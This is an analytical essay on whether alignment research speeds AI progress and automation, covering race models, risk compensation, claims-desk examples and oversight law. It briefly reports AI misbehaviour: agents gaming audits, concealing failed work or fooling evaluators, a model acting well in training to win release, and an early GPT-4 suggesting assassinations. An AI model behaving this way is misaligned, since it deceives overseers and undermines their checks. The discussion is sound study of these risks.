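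The model by Trager and his co-authors has the same two regions. When firms are cautious enough to hold back, small safety improvements may achieve nothing. When firms are already at the highest performance they can practically reach, every improvement reduces risk. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when firms are careless. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement could increase risk in the model, but that this is highly unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the winner would have to be decided by a particular rule.

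Having three firms in the simplified race also lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 37 to 14 per cent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms to their model makes the race faster and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose on average from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

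In that model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A cheaper way to align an AI system would also free up resources, so its effect could depend on how many firms are racing. But it would also make safety cheaper relative to speed, which gives firms a reason to invest more in safety.

Faster safety research can even encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and disaster is possible only when the leader's capability is above a safety threshold. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest version, disasters occur at a constant rate *λ* above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and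 shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain pacing, in which they advance together no faster than the threshold. Between these two values, either can happen.

Let *α* be 2, *β* be 1 and *λ* be 0.3. When the threshold advances at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. When it advances at 90 per cent of their top speed, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing is stable and racing is not. Racing is less tempting because a firm that stays within the threshold can now go almost as fast. But if researchers instead made it less dangerous to be above the threshold, cutting *λ* to 0.05, the firms would race again. So it matters whether research lets firms go further safely or only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous.

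### Evidence from cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of new car safety features by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that the features saved people inside cars while more pedestrians died, so some of the harm fell on people who had no control over the driving.

According to Trammell, many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. Modeling Cooperation writes that compensation usually reduces but doesn't eliminate the benefits of safety technologies such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Trammell thinks some studies may have missed slow changes, since drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer and governments take time to raise speed limits. He also repeats an old thought experiment, in which drivers would surely take more care if seatbelts were illegal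 and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest.

The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Trammell suggests this is because racing drivers have much more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, since going slightly faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes.

An insurer using AI agents is in some ways more like a racing team than a commuter, because it can measure the agents' error rate and saves money on every review it drops. It may therefore respond to an improvement within months. Businesses may also compensate for safety improvements more than ordinary drivers did, by taking more risks.

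### Do errors restrain ordinary business use?

Interviews with companies that run agents suggest that businesses often respond to safer agents by using them more freely. Many have plenty of room to do so, because they use agents less freely than they would if the agents never erred. Whether this raises total harm depends on how good their checks were.

Suppose a review at an insurer's claims desk costs $10, and the cost of an error varies by claim, with any amount from $0 to $1,000 equally likely. The insurer knows this cost in advance and skips a review when it would cost more than the errors it would catch. The table shows the average loss per claim from errors that get through, first with handlers who catch every error they review and then with handlers who catch half.

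| Agent's error rate | Claims left unread by an insurer with perfect handlers | Loss per claim with perfect handlers | Loss per claim with handlers who catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $0.50 | $26.00 |
| 5% | 20% | $1.00 | $14.50 |
| 2% | 50% | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| 1% | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.1% | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 |

If handlers catch every error in the claims they review, losses from errors grow tenfold as the agent becomes ten times as accurate. Losses fall only once there are no reviews left to drop. The insurer's total cost for reviews and errors still falls, from $9.50 to $5 a claim. If handlers miss half the errors, losses fall at every step as the agent improves. Real reviewers tire and overlook things, so the second pattern is probably closer to the truth for many companies.

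Businesses also have some protection against the dangerous valley. Jensen and colleagues note that making a system safe may reduce its performance little or not at all if customers buy only safe systems, giving self-driving cars as an example. An insurer pays for many of its agent's mistakes and can bring the reviews back if complaints rise. This protection is weakest when mistakes hurt people who never complain, such as customers who accept a wrongful refusal.

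### Does danger restrain the release of powerful models?

Safer AI sometimes leads to more total harm. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating named leaders of the field. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release this version, and further training produced one that it could release. Trammell suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

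Guest and colleagues point out that a badly aligned model may also stay unreleased because it is not useful. Fixing a model's overselling could then lead to its release even though it is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of viruses. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra knowing that it sometimes concealed failed work, so faults of this kind do not seem to hold back releases much.

Other evidence suggests that restraint is weak. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and concludes that competing firms are mostly putting off the problem of catastrophic risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development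 so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies agreed. Leaders who ask for a general slowdown would presumably choose to go slower if their rivals did too.

That month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI.

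If danger barely restrains developers, making AI safer gives them little reason to take more risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter racing at all. In Gan's model of three racing labs, when each lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show that safety work can greatly reduce the risk even if nobody slows down.

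People may also respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. If company leaders behave the same way, a safety breakthrough would make them reckless mainly when it left some of them further behind.

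Trammell expects compensation to become stronger, though, if developers can build systems that could bring enormous benefits but carry a large risk of disaster, because fear would then hold them back more. Aschenbrenner expected alignment to become the binding constraint in the same situation. If he is right, alignment research will be most commercially valuable when a partial solution is most likely to lead developers into the dangerous valley.

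### Fixes that hide the fault

The earlier examples assume real improvements, but a fix that only hides a fault can also increase use, without reducing the harm per use. Suppose the claims agent makes errors in 8 per cent of drafts. Each error would cost $200 if missed, but handlers catch them all. The vendor trains the agent to do better on an audit, but the agent learns to write summaries that look complete to the auditors. The audited error rate falls to 1 per cent, so the insurer drops its reviews, expecting to lose an average of $2 a claim. It loses $16 a claim instead, because the true error rate is still 8 per cent.

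Guest and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers were training a robot to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A capable AI system with dangerous aims might deceive its developers on purpose, by behaving well in training so that they would release it.

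A fix can also work on today's systems but fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not correct the rude behavior of its Bing chatbot, Sydney, before release. The techniques available might not have worked on more capable systems, so a polite Sydney could have led people to think alignment was easier than it is. Sydney's rudeness instead alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm.

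In Trammell's model, such a mistake could greatly reduce the chance of survival. Suppose *k* is 1, there is no ceiling, and safety work is 4. A lab that judges the risk correctly chooses a *C* of 3, and the chance of survival is 47 per cent. If the lab instead believes its system is as safe as safety work of 8 would make it, it chooses a *C* of 7, and the chance falls to 17 per cent.

The insurer would probably discover its mistake within months, as appeals and complaints came in, and could start reading the drafts again. But if a fault is rare and catastrophic, a developer would learn very little from years without an accident. A system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one.

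## Should alignment researchers choose different work?

A researcher choosing a project can compare how much it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe with how much it would speed up AI progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a project would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and that each day of faster progress adds 0.01 points. The project is then worth doing if it speeds up progress by fewer than 10 days. In general, if a project cuts the risk by *r* points and each day adds *c* points, the speedup must be less than *r*/*c* days.

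### What a day costs

Faster progress adds risk mainly because it leaves less time to make AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers hurry, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers learn less before the next level arrives. If each day of delay cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a year's delay would cut it by about 3.7 points. Readers who find that implausible can substitute their own daily figure.

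The result depends heavily on the estimated speed-up. Christiano thought his early work, including RLHF, brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, which is under the limit. If RLHF brought powerful AI 4 to 8 weeks closer, as Habryka's figures imply, it would need to have cut the risk by 0.28 to 0.56 points. Some projects may even slow AI down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a company cannot use the same computing power both for safety research and to advance the frontier.

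To include displacement and the benefits of AI, we can measure everything in deaths, a crude but workable unit. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, 0.1 percentage points of risk equals 8 million deaths on average, and 0.01 points equals 800,000. Suppose each day of faster progress also makes 100 million people lose their jobs one working day earlier. Someone who considers 500 years of lost work as bad as one death would count this as 800 deaths. Suppose each day also saves 400 lives through earlier medicines and other benefits. The table shows the largest speed-up at which the project is still worth doing, first with the original figures and then for someone who thinks AI is far less dangerous.

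| What counts | Project cuts risk by 0.1 points, each day adds 0.01 | Both figures 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | 10 days | 10 days |
| Catastrophe and displacement | Just under 10 days | 5 days |
| Catastrophe and earlier benefits | Just over 10 days | 20 days |
| All three | Just under 10 days | 6.7 days |

Displacement hardly matters to someone who thinks each day of faster progress is very dangerous, but it halves the limit for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. The benefits also matter more to the second person. If the benefits saved over 800 lives a day, about half a per cent of the world's daily deaths, they would outweigh the added risk, and any speed-up would be welcome if there were no displacement. People who also care about future generations, or who expect displacement itself to end in a catastrophic loss of human influence, would give catastrophe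 even more weight.

The table also assumes that a project speeds up everything equally. A fix for overselling might bring powerful AI forward by a day at most, but bring a million job losses forward by 30 working days. With the smaller risk figures, the harm would be equivalent to 800 + 240 = 1,040 deaths. The project would still be worth doing, because it prevents 8,000 deaths.

### The case for carrying on

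Suppose there is one alignment researcher for every ten people working on capabilities, and a tenth of each alignment researcher's effort accidentally helps capabilities. This adds 1 per cent to the effort on capabilities. If progress grows with the square root of effort, AI advances about 0.5 per cent faster, which saves about nine days over five years. If each of those days adds 0.01 points of risk, alignment research as a whole would need to cut the risk by only 0.09 points to make up for it.

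Researchers who avoided everything useful would also lose practical skill. The physicist Michael Nielsen, a critic of practical alignment work, grants in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that people make progress most easily on concrete problems, because they can test their ideas on real systems. He thinks they fool themselves more easily in abstract work. A team that has never trained a useful model may also struggle to persuade a company to change how it trains one.

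But a few projects can have effects far above the average, and a single project like RLHF could use up the whole field's nine days. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If that is right, a tenth greatly underestimates how much their effort has helped capabilities.

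In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks people to stop advancing capabilities for their own sake, but exempts advances that are a regretted side effect of alignment research. He doesn't want them to stop forever, because he thinks humanity will eventually have to build AGI. But he thinks AGI will kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing.

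This caution makes most sense if some safety research has to happen in sequence. Suppose the necessary ideas would take ten years to develop, because each builds on the last, and dangerous AI is 11 years away. Speeding up AI by one year would do no harm, but speeding it up by two would be fatal, and hiring more researchers would not help. If anyone knew these dates, it would be badly wrong to assign the same harm to every day of speedup. Since nobody does, each day adds some chance that dangerous AI arrives before the ideas are ready, and a rough estimate of harm per day is still a reasonable guide.

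### Work that companies will not do

In his Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt makes a narrower recommendation, that people who care about safety work on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual research, rather than on the faults that show up in ordinary programming. Companies have reason to fix ordinary faults themselves, and helping them would partly just make them more successful, which he considers bad because it would speed up AI progress. He would rather press companies to move some of their effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness.

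Greenblatt gives two reasons for working on the hardest cases. He expects companies to hand over most safety research to AI systems, possibly in a great hurry, and those systems will have to do well on confusing problems whose answers people cannot judge. He also points out that a careless AI has to be more capable to be as useful as a careful one, and more capable systems are more dangerous. He is not very confident in his advice, because companies might neglect the ordinary faults too, and he thinks catastrophe would be very likely if nobody ever fixed them.

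His advice makes sense for routine faults, whether or not one worries about jobs. If a researcher brings the fix for overselling at claims desks forward by three weeks, some handlers lose three weeks of work, and insurers get honest drafts three weeks sooner. Both effects are small, so the main drawback is that the researcher could have spent the time on work that nobody else would do.

For hard-to-check work, where alignment research could be a year or more ahead of companies, a researcher who follows Greenblatt's advice may do more for safety but also bring forward more job displacement.

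The advice also has critics within AI safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same weaknesses hold back AI in alignment research and in AI research generally. Models reason poorly about messy concepts and are unreliable when there is no known right answer, so fixing these weaknesses would probably speed up both. The essay adds that people could not hand safety research to a highly capable model unless they also trusted it, and that trust may be harder to achieve than capability.

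A reply in the comments compares making a model better at philosophy to teaching it Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One speaker could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving how it does so in English. Similarly, the commenter thinks, training in moral philosophy could help with alignment while adding little to AI research, which companies are already pushing as hard as they can. The commenter worries more about skills that companies are not training and that would help an AI seize power, such as finding flaws in the methods people use to contain it. A small group of researchers could make a large difference to how good models become at these skills.

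### Convincing but wrong

Abram Demski, a safety researcher, would accept somewhat faster AI development if it reduced "slop", meaning AI output that looks good but is worthless. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), he describes asking models for new mathematical proofs. The proofs looked plausible, but one step would assume what was to be proved. As the models improved, the errors took him longer to find. Those models are now obsolete, and a computer can check a proof written in the right form, but no computer can check a plan for keeping a superhuman AI safe.

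Demski builds on a scenario by another researcher, John Wentworth, in which a company asks its AI how to align a much more capable successor. The AI gives a convincing but wrong answer, the company acts on it, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late. The AI is not plotting against anyone. An AI that knew the limits of its knowledge could have prevented the disaster by answering "I don't know", if the company listened. Demski concedes that if companies would ignore such a warning, sharing almost any useful insight with them is a bad idea.

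Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, replied that an AI that produces slop is simply one that does not work very well. If its safety ideas are worthless, its ideas for improving itself should be worthless too, so it could not build the dangerous successor. Fixing the slop would then remove an obstacle to dangerous AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point about alignment in general, noting that developers cannot automate research well with unsafe or uncontrollable systems.

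Demski answered that people can quickly test whether an idea improves an AI today, but not what it will lead to years later. So they throw out ideas that fail at once and keep those that work at first but cause trouble later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise warns that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. In tests by Sherburn and by Baig and colleagues, models did far better at scored experiments than at judging safety proposals, which fits this view.

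Another commenter put Demski's proposal into numbers. Work against slop might bring AI that can help with safety research three days closer and dangerous AI only one day closer, which would give researchers two more days to use the help. Byrnes thinks the ratio is one to one. He believes the main obstacle to dangerous AI is that AI can't correctly understand complicated new subjects, and that fixing slop means removing this obstacle. Safety researchers would then get no extra time with the better AI, and everyone would have one day less to prepare in other ways.

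Byrnes also argued that companies must solve this problem on the way to superhuman AI, so the benefits will come anyway. Solving it early would help only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, then delayed dangerous AI for longer than it would if the problem were solved later. He doubts this because he thinks there is already far more computing power than dangerous AI would need.

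Demski agrees that his proposal would speed up capabilities. He compares it to giving a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs magic shoes that make him faster, but also more alert and wiser. Whether the proposal helps depends on how much speed and how much wisdom it adds, and neither Demski nor Byrnes has measured that. The tests of research skill also don't show that anyone can improve a model's judgement of safety proposals without improving its ordinary AI research. Someone could test this by training a model to judge safety proposals and then checking whether it had also become better at that research.

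### Nielsen's critique

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. Similarly, he thought AI would have remained a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into doing terrible things. But he was torn about what researchers should do, because practical work may also be the only way to build safe systems.

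Two years later, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen took a firmer position. He describes alignment as safety that the market supplies, since customers, investors and governments all want AI that behaves well. But the market supplies too little protection against dangerous technologies that powerful AI could help people discover, such as engineered viruses. Perfectly obedient AI would not remove this danger, because some people would give it terrible orders or build versions without safeguards. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity in other parts of society, especially governance and defence. He thinks an additional person can nearly always contribute more there.

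This advice is for the next person choosing what to work on, so it would become weaker as more people followed it. Somebody still has to work on keeping AI under control, and Nielsen accepts that this work may well be helpful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests, as a compromise, looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without also giving users fine control over what the AI does. Such methods would be less useful to terrorists. Presumably they would also be less useful to insurers.

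Nielsen is worried about catastrophe, not jobs, so his question is a poor guide to displacement. A public test for sycophancy would build capacity outside AI companies by letting regulators and customers check a vendor's product. But if insurers trusted the test, it could also end human reviews sooner than a better agent would.

### Tests for side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose a test that researchers can apply to their own work. Researchers measure how much a method improves a particular safety goal, and whether it also improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. The method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and ideally leave capabilities unchanged. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many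 neglected problems do not require this, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway.

Suppose one method cuts the share of claims drafts that oversell from 20 to 10 per cent and leaves general test scores unchanged. Another cuts it to 8 per cent but raises general scores by three points. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have reason to prefer the first method because it leaves general scores unchanged. The insurer doesn't care about general scores and might drop its reviews after either improvement.

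The test therefore predicts displacement poorly. Hendrycks and Mazeika count honesty and calibration as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. In the earlier example of a claims desk, an agent that flagged its doubtful drafts eliminated four fifths of the reviewing without becoming more accurate. A method for better flagging could pass the test and still eliminate more jobs than a method that made the agent slightly more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work could lead companies to deploy AI too early. They answered in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety efforts, but that a false sense of security could become a problem later.

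Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capabilities. Sycophancy was an exception, because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. A method that reduces sycophancy is therefore less likely to be just a general capability improvement.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a rule for funders based on such measurements. A fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities is below a set limit, and it would check every grant. The limit would be stricter when more safety work remained. This rule is easier to enforce than a general request to be careful, but a correlation cannot show whether a project caused a gain in capability, and it does not measure commercial value.

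*Misalignment or misuse?* proposes a lighter norm, that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious or irresponsible people. Researchers could easily add a sentence about who currently checks the kind of output they are improving, which would at least make the effect on jobs visible.

### Keeping results secret

Researchers can also do the work without publishing it. Demski illustrates the choice with an imaginary technique that makes a model apply what it knows in every relevant context. In one story, the inventors keep it secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, an AI devises safety measures that are extremely convincing but inadequate. The measures become the standard, people stop listening to the inventors, and humanity dies out. In the other story, the inventors publish, AI learns to assess safety proposals realistically, and progress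 is faster but safer.

One commenter preferred a middle course, in which the inventors tell a few trusted people and approach the leading companies only when little time remains. If the technique saved enough computing power, the inventors could demonstrate it on a small model and the companies would listen. Demski expected outsiders to find this harder every year, as training runs became more expensive. He admitted that his imaginary technique is unrealistically good.

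The value of secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the same idea. If a researcher kept a fix for routine overselling secret, a vendor that uses AI agents to search for fixes would probably find its own within days or weeks. Secrecy could delay an unusual idea by years, but such an idea may also do the most for safety, which makes the choice harder. The LessWrong essay on differential acceleration suggests that researchers commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous findings and ask critics to look for problems in their plans. Committing early helps because people who have just discovered something exciting have strong reasons to persuade themselves that they should publish it.

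### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Greenblatt's advice depends on which faults companies would fix anyway and how soon. Researchers can study this by recording when vendors start work on a fault and what prompted them. Demski and Byrnes disagree about whether better judgement on safety comes with an equal gain in dangerous ability. Nielsen and those who would continue alignment research disagree partly about how much sooner that research brings powerful AI and whether controlling such AI would remove most of the danger.

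Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Suppose a project would end reviews at a thousand claims desks three months early, and customers would get their money sooner. One person may care most about the handlers' wages, and another about a family waiting for money to repair a flooded house. Someone who cares most about future generations may consider both minor compared with a tiny change in the risk of extinction.

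People can also want slower automation for different reasons. Greenblatt objects to faster progress because he thinks it is dangerous, so good evidence that it was safe should change his mind. Someone who thinks workers are entitled to time to adjust, or that humans should keep making decisions about other people's lives, could accept the same evidence and still want slower automation.

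## Does this strengthen the case for rules on deployment?

Insurers have handlers read every draft their AI agents write because many drafts are wrong, not because a law requires it. The handlers keep their jobs as a side effect. Unreliable AI slows automation across the economy in the same way, at a pace nobody chose. The argument is that if these errors disappear, people who still want a slower pace will have to set it deliberately through *deployment governance*, meaning laws, standards and company rules on where, how and with what oversight AI may be used.

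Old databases, wary customers and slow organisations would hold some automation back even if agents made no errors. But companies are working to remove these accidental limits too, and few seem to have deliberate ones ready to replace them. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while one in five had mature rules for governing them.

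A limit on errors slows automation only until the AI is good enough to meet it, so better alignment weakens the limit's effect. But a rule that requires a human signature or a 60-day delay will slow automation however good the AI becomes.

### Limits on errors

Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum reliability scores that an agent should reach before it works unsupervised. They cite strict limits from other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The strictest level of an international standard for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000.

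Showing that an agent meets a strict limit on its error rate takes a lot of evidence. If the agent decides *n* randomly chosen claims without an error, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The agent would have to decide 60 claims without an error to show a rate below 5 per cent, 3,000 to show one below 0.1 per cent, and 300,000 to show one below one in 100,000. Somebody has to check all those decisions, so a strict limit adds reviewing work before the agent can work without review.

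Minimum scores are only a proposal, but permits for driverless vehicles already work in a similar way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026) reports that the state opened its roads to tests of autonomous heavy trucks in April 2026 and that Kodiak received the first permit for them in August. Texas also has a new law on autonomous vehicles. An autonomous vehicle drove into flood water there in April, according to *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (ABC13 Houston, 2026).

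The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the California DMV in August over its new permits for driverless trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union obstructionist. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a permit system built around safety can't account for lost jobs. A truck with a perfect safety record would put drivers' jobs at greater risk than a dangerous one would.

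Liability also arises from errors. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, prefers product liability to a system of official approvals as a way to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. New EU liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, expressly cover software, and an injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules apply to injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so a homeowner whose claim an agent wrongly refused would still have to rely on other law.

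If stricter liability raised the cost of an error from $200 to $600, the insurer would keep its $10 reviews until the error rate fell to about 1.7 per cent, rather than 5 per cent. The handlers would still lose their jobs, but only once the agent reached that lower rate.

### Rules that require a person

The best-known oversight rule, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

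The oversight requirement protects jobs less than it seems to. The article requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must do so, with exceptions for the police and border control. For other uses, the oversight must fit the risks and the system's autonomy, so one employee with a dashboard and a stop button might be enough for thousands of decisions a day. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of claims for spoiled food.

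The article also does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, gives the new date for uses such as hiring as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

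California's rule on refusals of medical treatment is stricter and already in force. The licensed professional who decides must also consider the patient's own history. Arizona's similar law took effect in July 2026. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

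None of these laws sets how many people must make the decisions, as a staffing minimum does. California, for example, requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two intensive care patients, however good their monitoring software becomes. In 2023 and 2024, the state's legislature passed bills requiring a trained person on board every heavy autonomous truck, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

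### What reviewers miss

A handler who reads 40 drafts a day sees about eight bad ones a day when the agent's error rate is 20 per cent, but only about one every 25 working days when it is 0.1 per cent. Few people would keep reading carefully when errors are that rare.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to monitor the machine, but she cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They also lose the skills they need to take over when the machine fails, because they rarely use them.

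Newer experiments had similar results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help. Recruiters given a better AI made less effort and judged less accurately than those given a worse one. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82 to 46 per cent.

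A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This counts against laws that permanently require human review, since review would do the most damage once the AI was better than its reviewers.

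Human review of software's decisions is sometimes only nominal. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by making flawed software look acceptable and shifting the blame onto its operators. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company.

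Green would make agencies show in advance that the software suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, but this is difficult to show. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

Airport software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An insurer could do the same by planting errors in 2 per cent of the drafts. A handler who reads 40 drafts a day would see about four planted errors a week, which would keep the handler alert and let the insurer measure what share of errors its staff catch. A regulator could require a minimum catch rate instead of a signature.

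Reviews that pass such a test would still be expensive. If the error rate is 0.1 per cent and each error costs $200, a $10 review prevents an average loss of at most 20 cents. A law that requires the review anyway would need a justification other than accuracy, such as protecting the handlers' jobs or a customer's right to an answer from somebody who can be held responsible.

### Notices and taxes

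A government can protect workers without asking them to catch errors. Under a 1988 federal law, US employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, usually those affecting 50 or more people at one site. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report the effects of AI on their workforce, including jobs they leave unfilled. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

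The notice law would not help the ten handlers at the claims desk, because there are too few of them and an insurer that doesn't replace people who leave has no layoffs to announce. If the Hawley-Warner bill applied to the insurer, it would make such job losses visible but would not delay them.

A tax on automation would affect the insurer's decision directly. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in October 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. If the insurer had to pay *t* dollars for each draft it sent out unread, it would stop reviewing only when the agent's error rate fell below

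(10 − *t*)/200

Without a tax, the insurer saves money by dropping the reviews once the error rate falls below 5 per cent. With a tax of $3 a case, the rate must fall below 3.5 per cent. At 4 per cent, dropping the reviews would save $2 a case before tax, which is less than the tax, so the insurer would keep them. If the agent improved to 3 per cent, the insurer would pay the tax and drop the reviews. A small tax therefore prevents only automation that saves little, and only a tax of $10 or more would keep the handlers permanently.

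Existing US taxes encourage automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Taxing the two equally would therefore slow some automation without any special tax on machines.

### Amodei's plan

The rules so far apply to companies that use or sell AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the development of AI itself. He called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a US law.

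Under this law, AI companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new leading model or using it internally. Outsiders would test and audit the companies, and evaluators with much the same access as employees would work inside them. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

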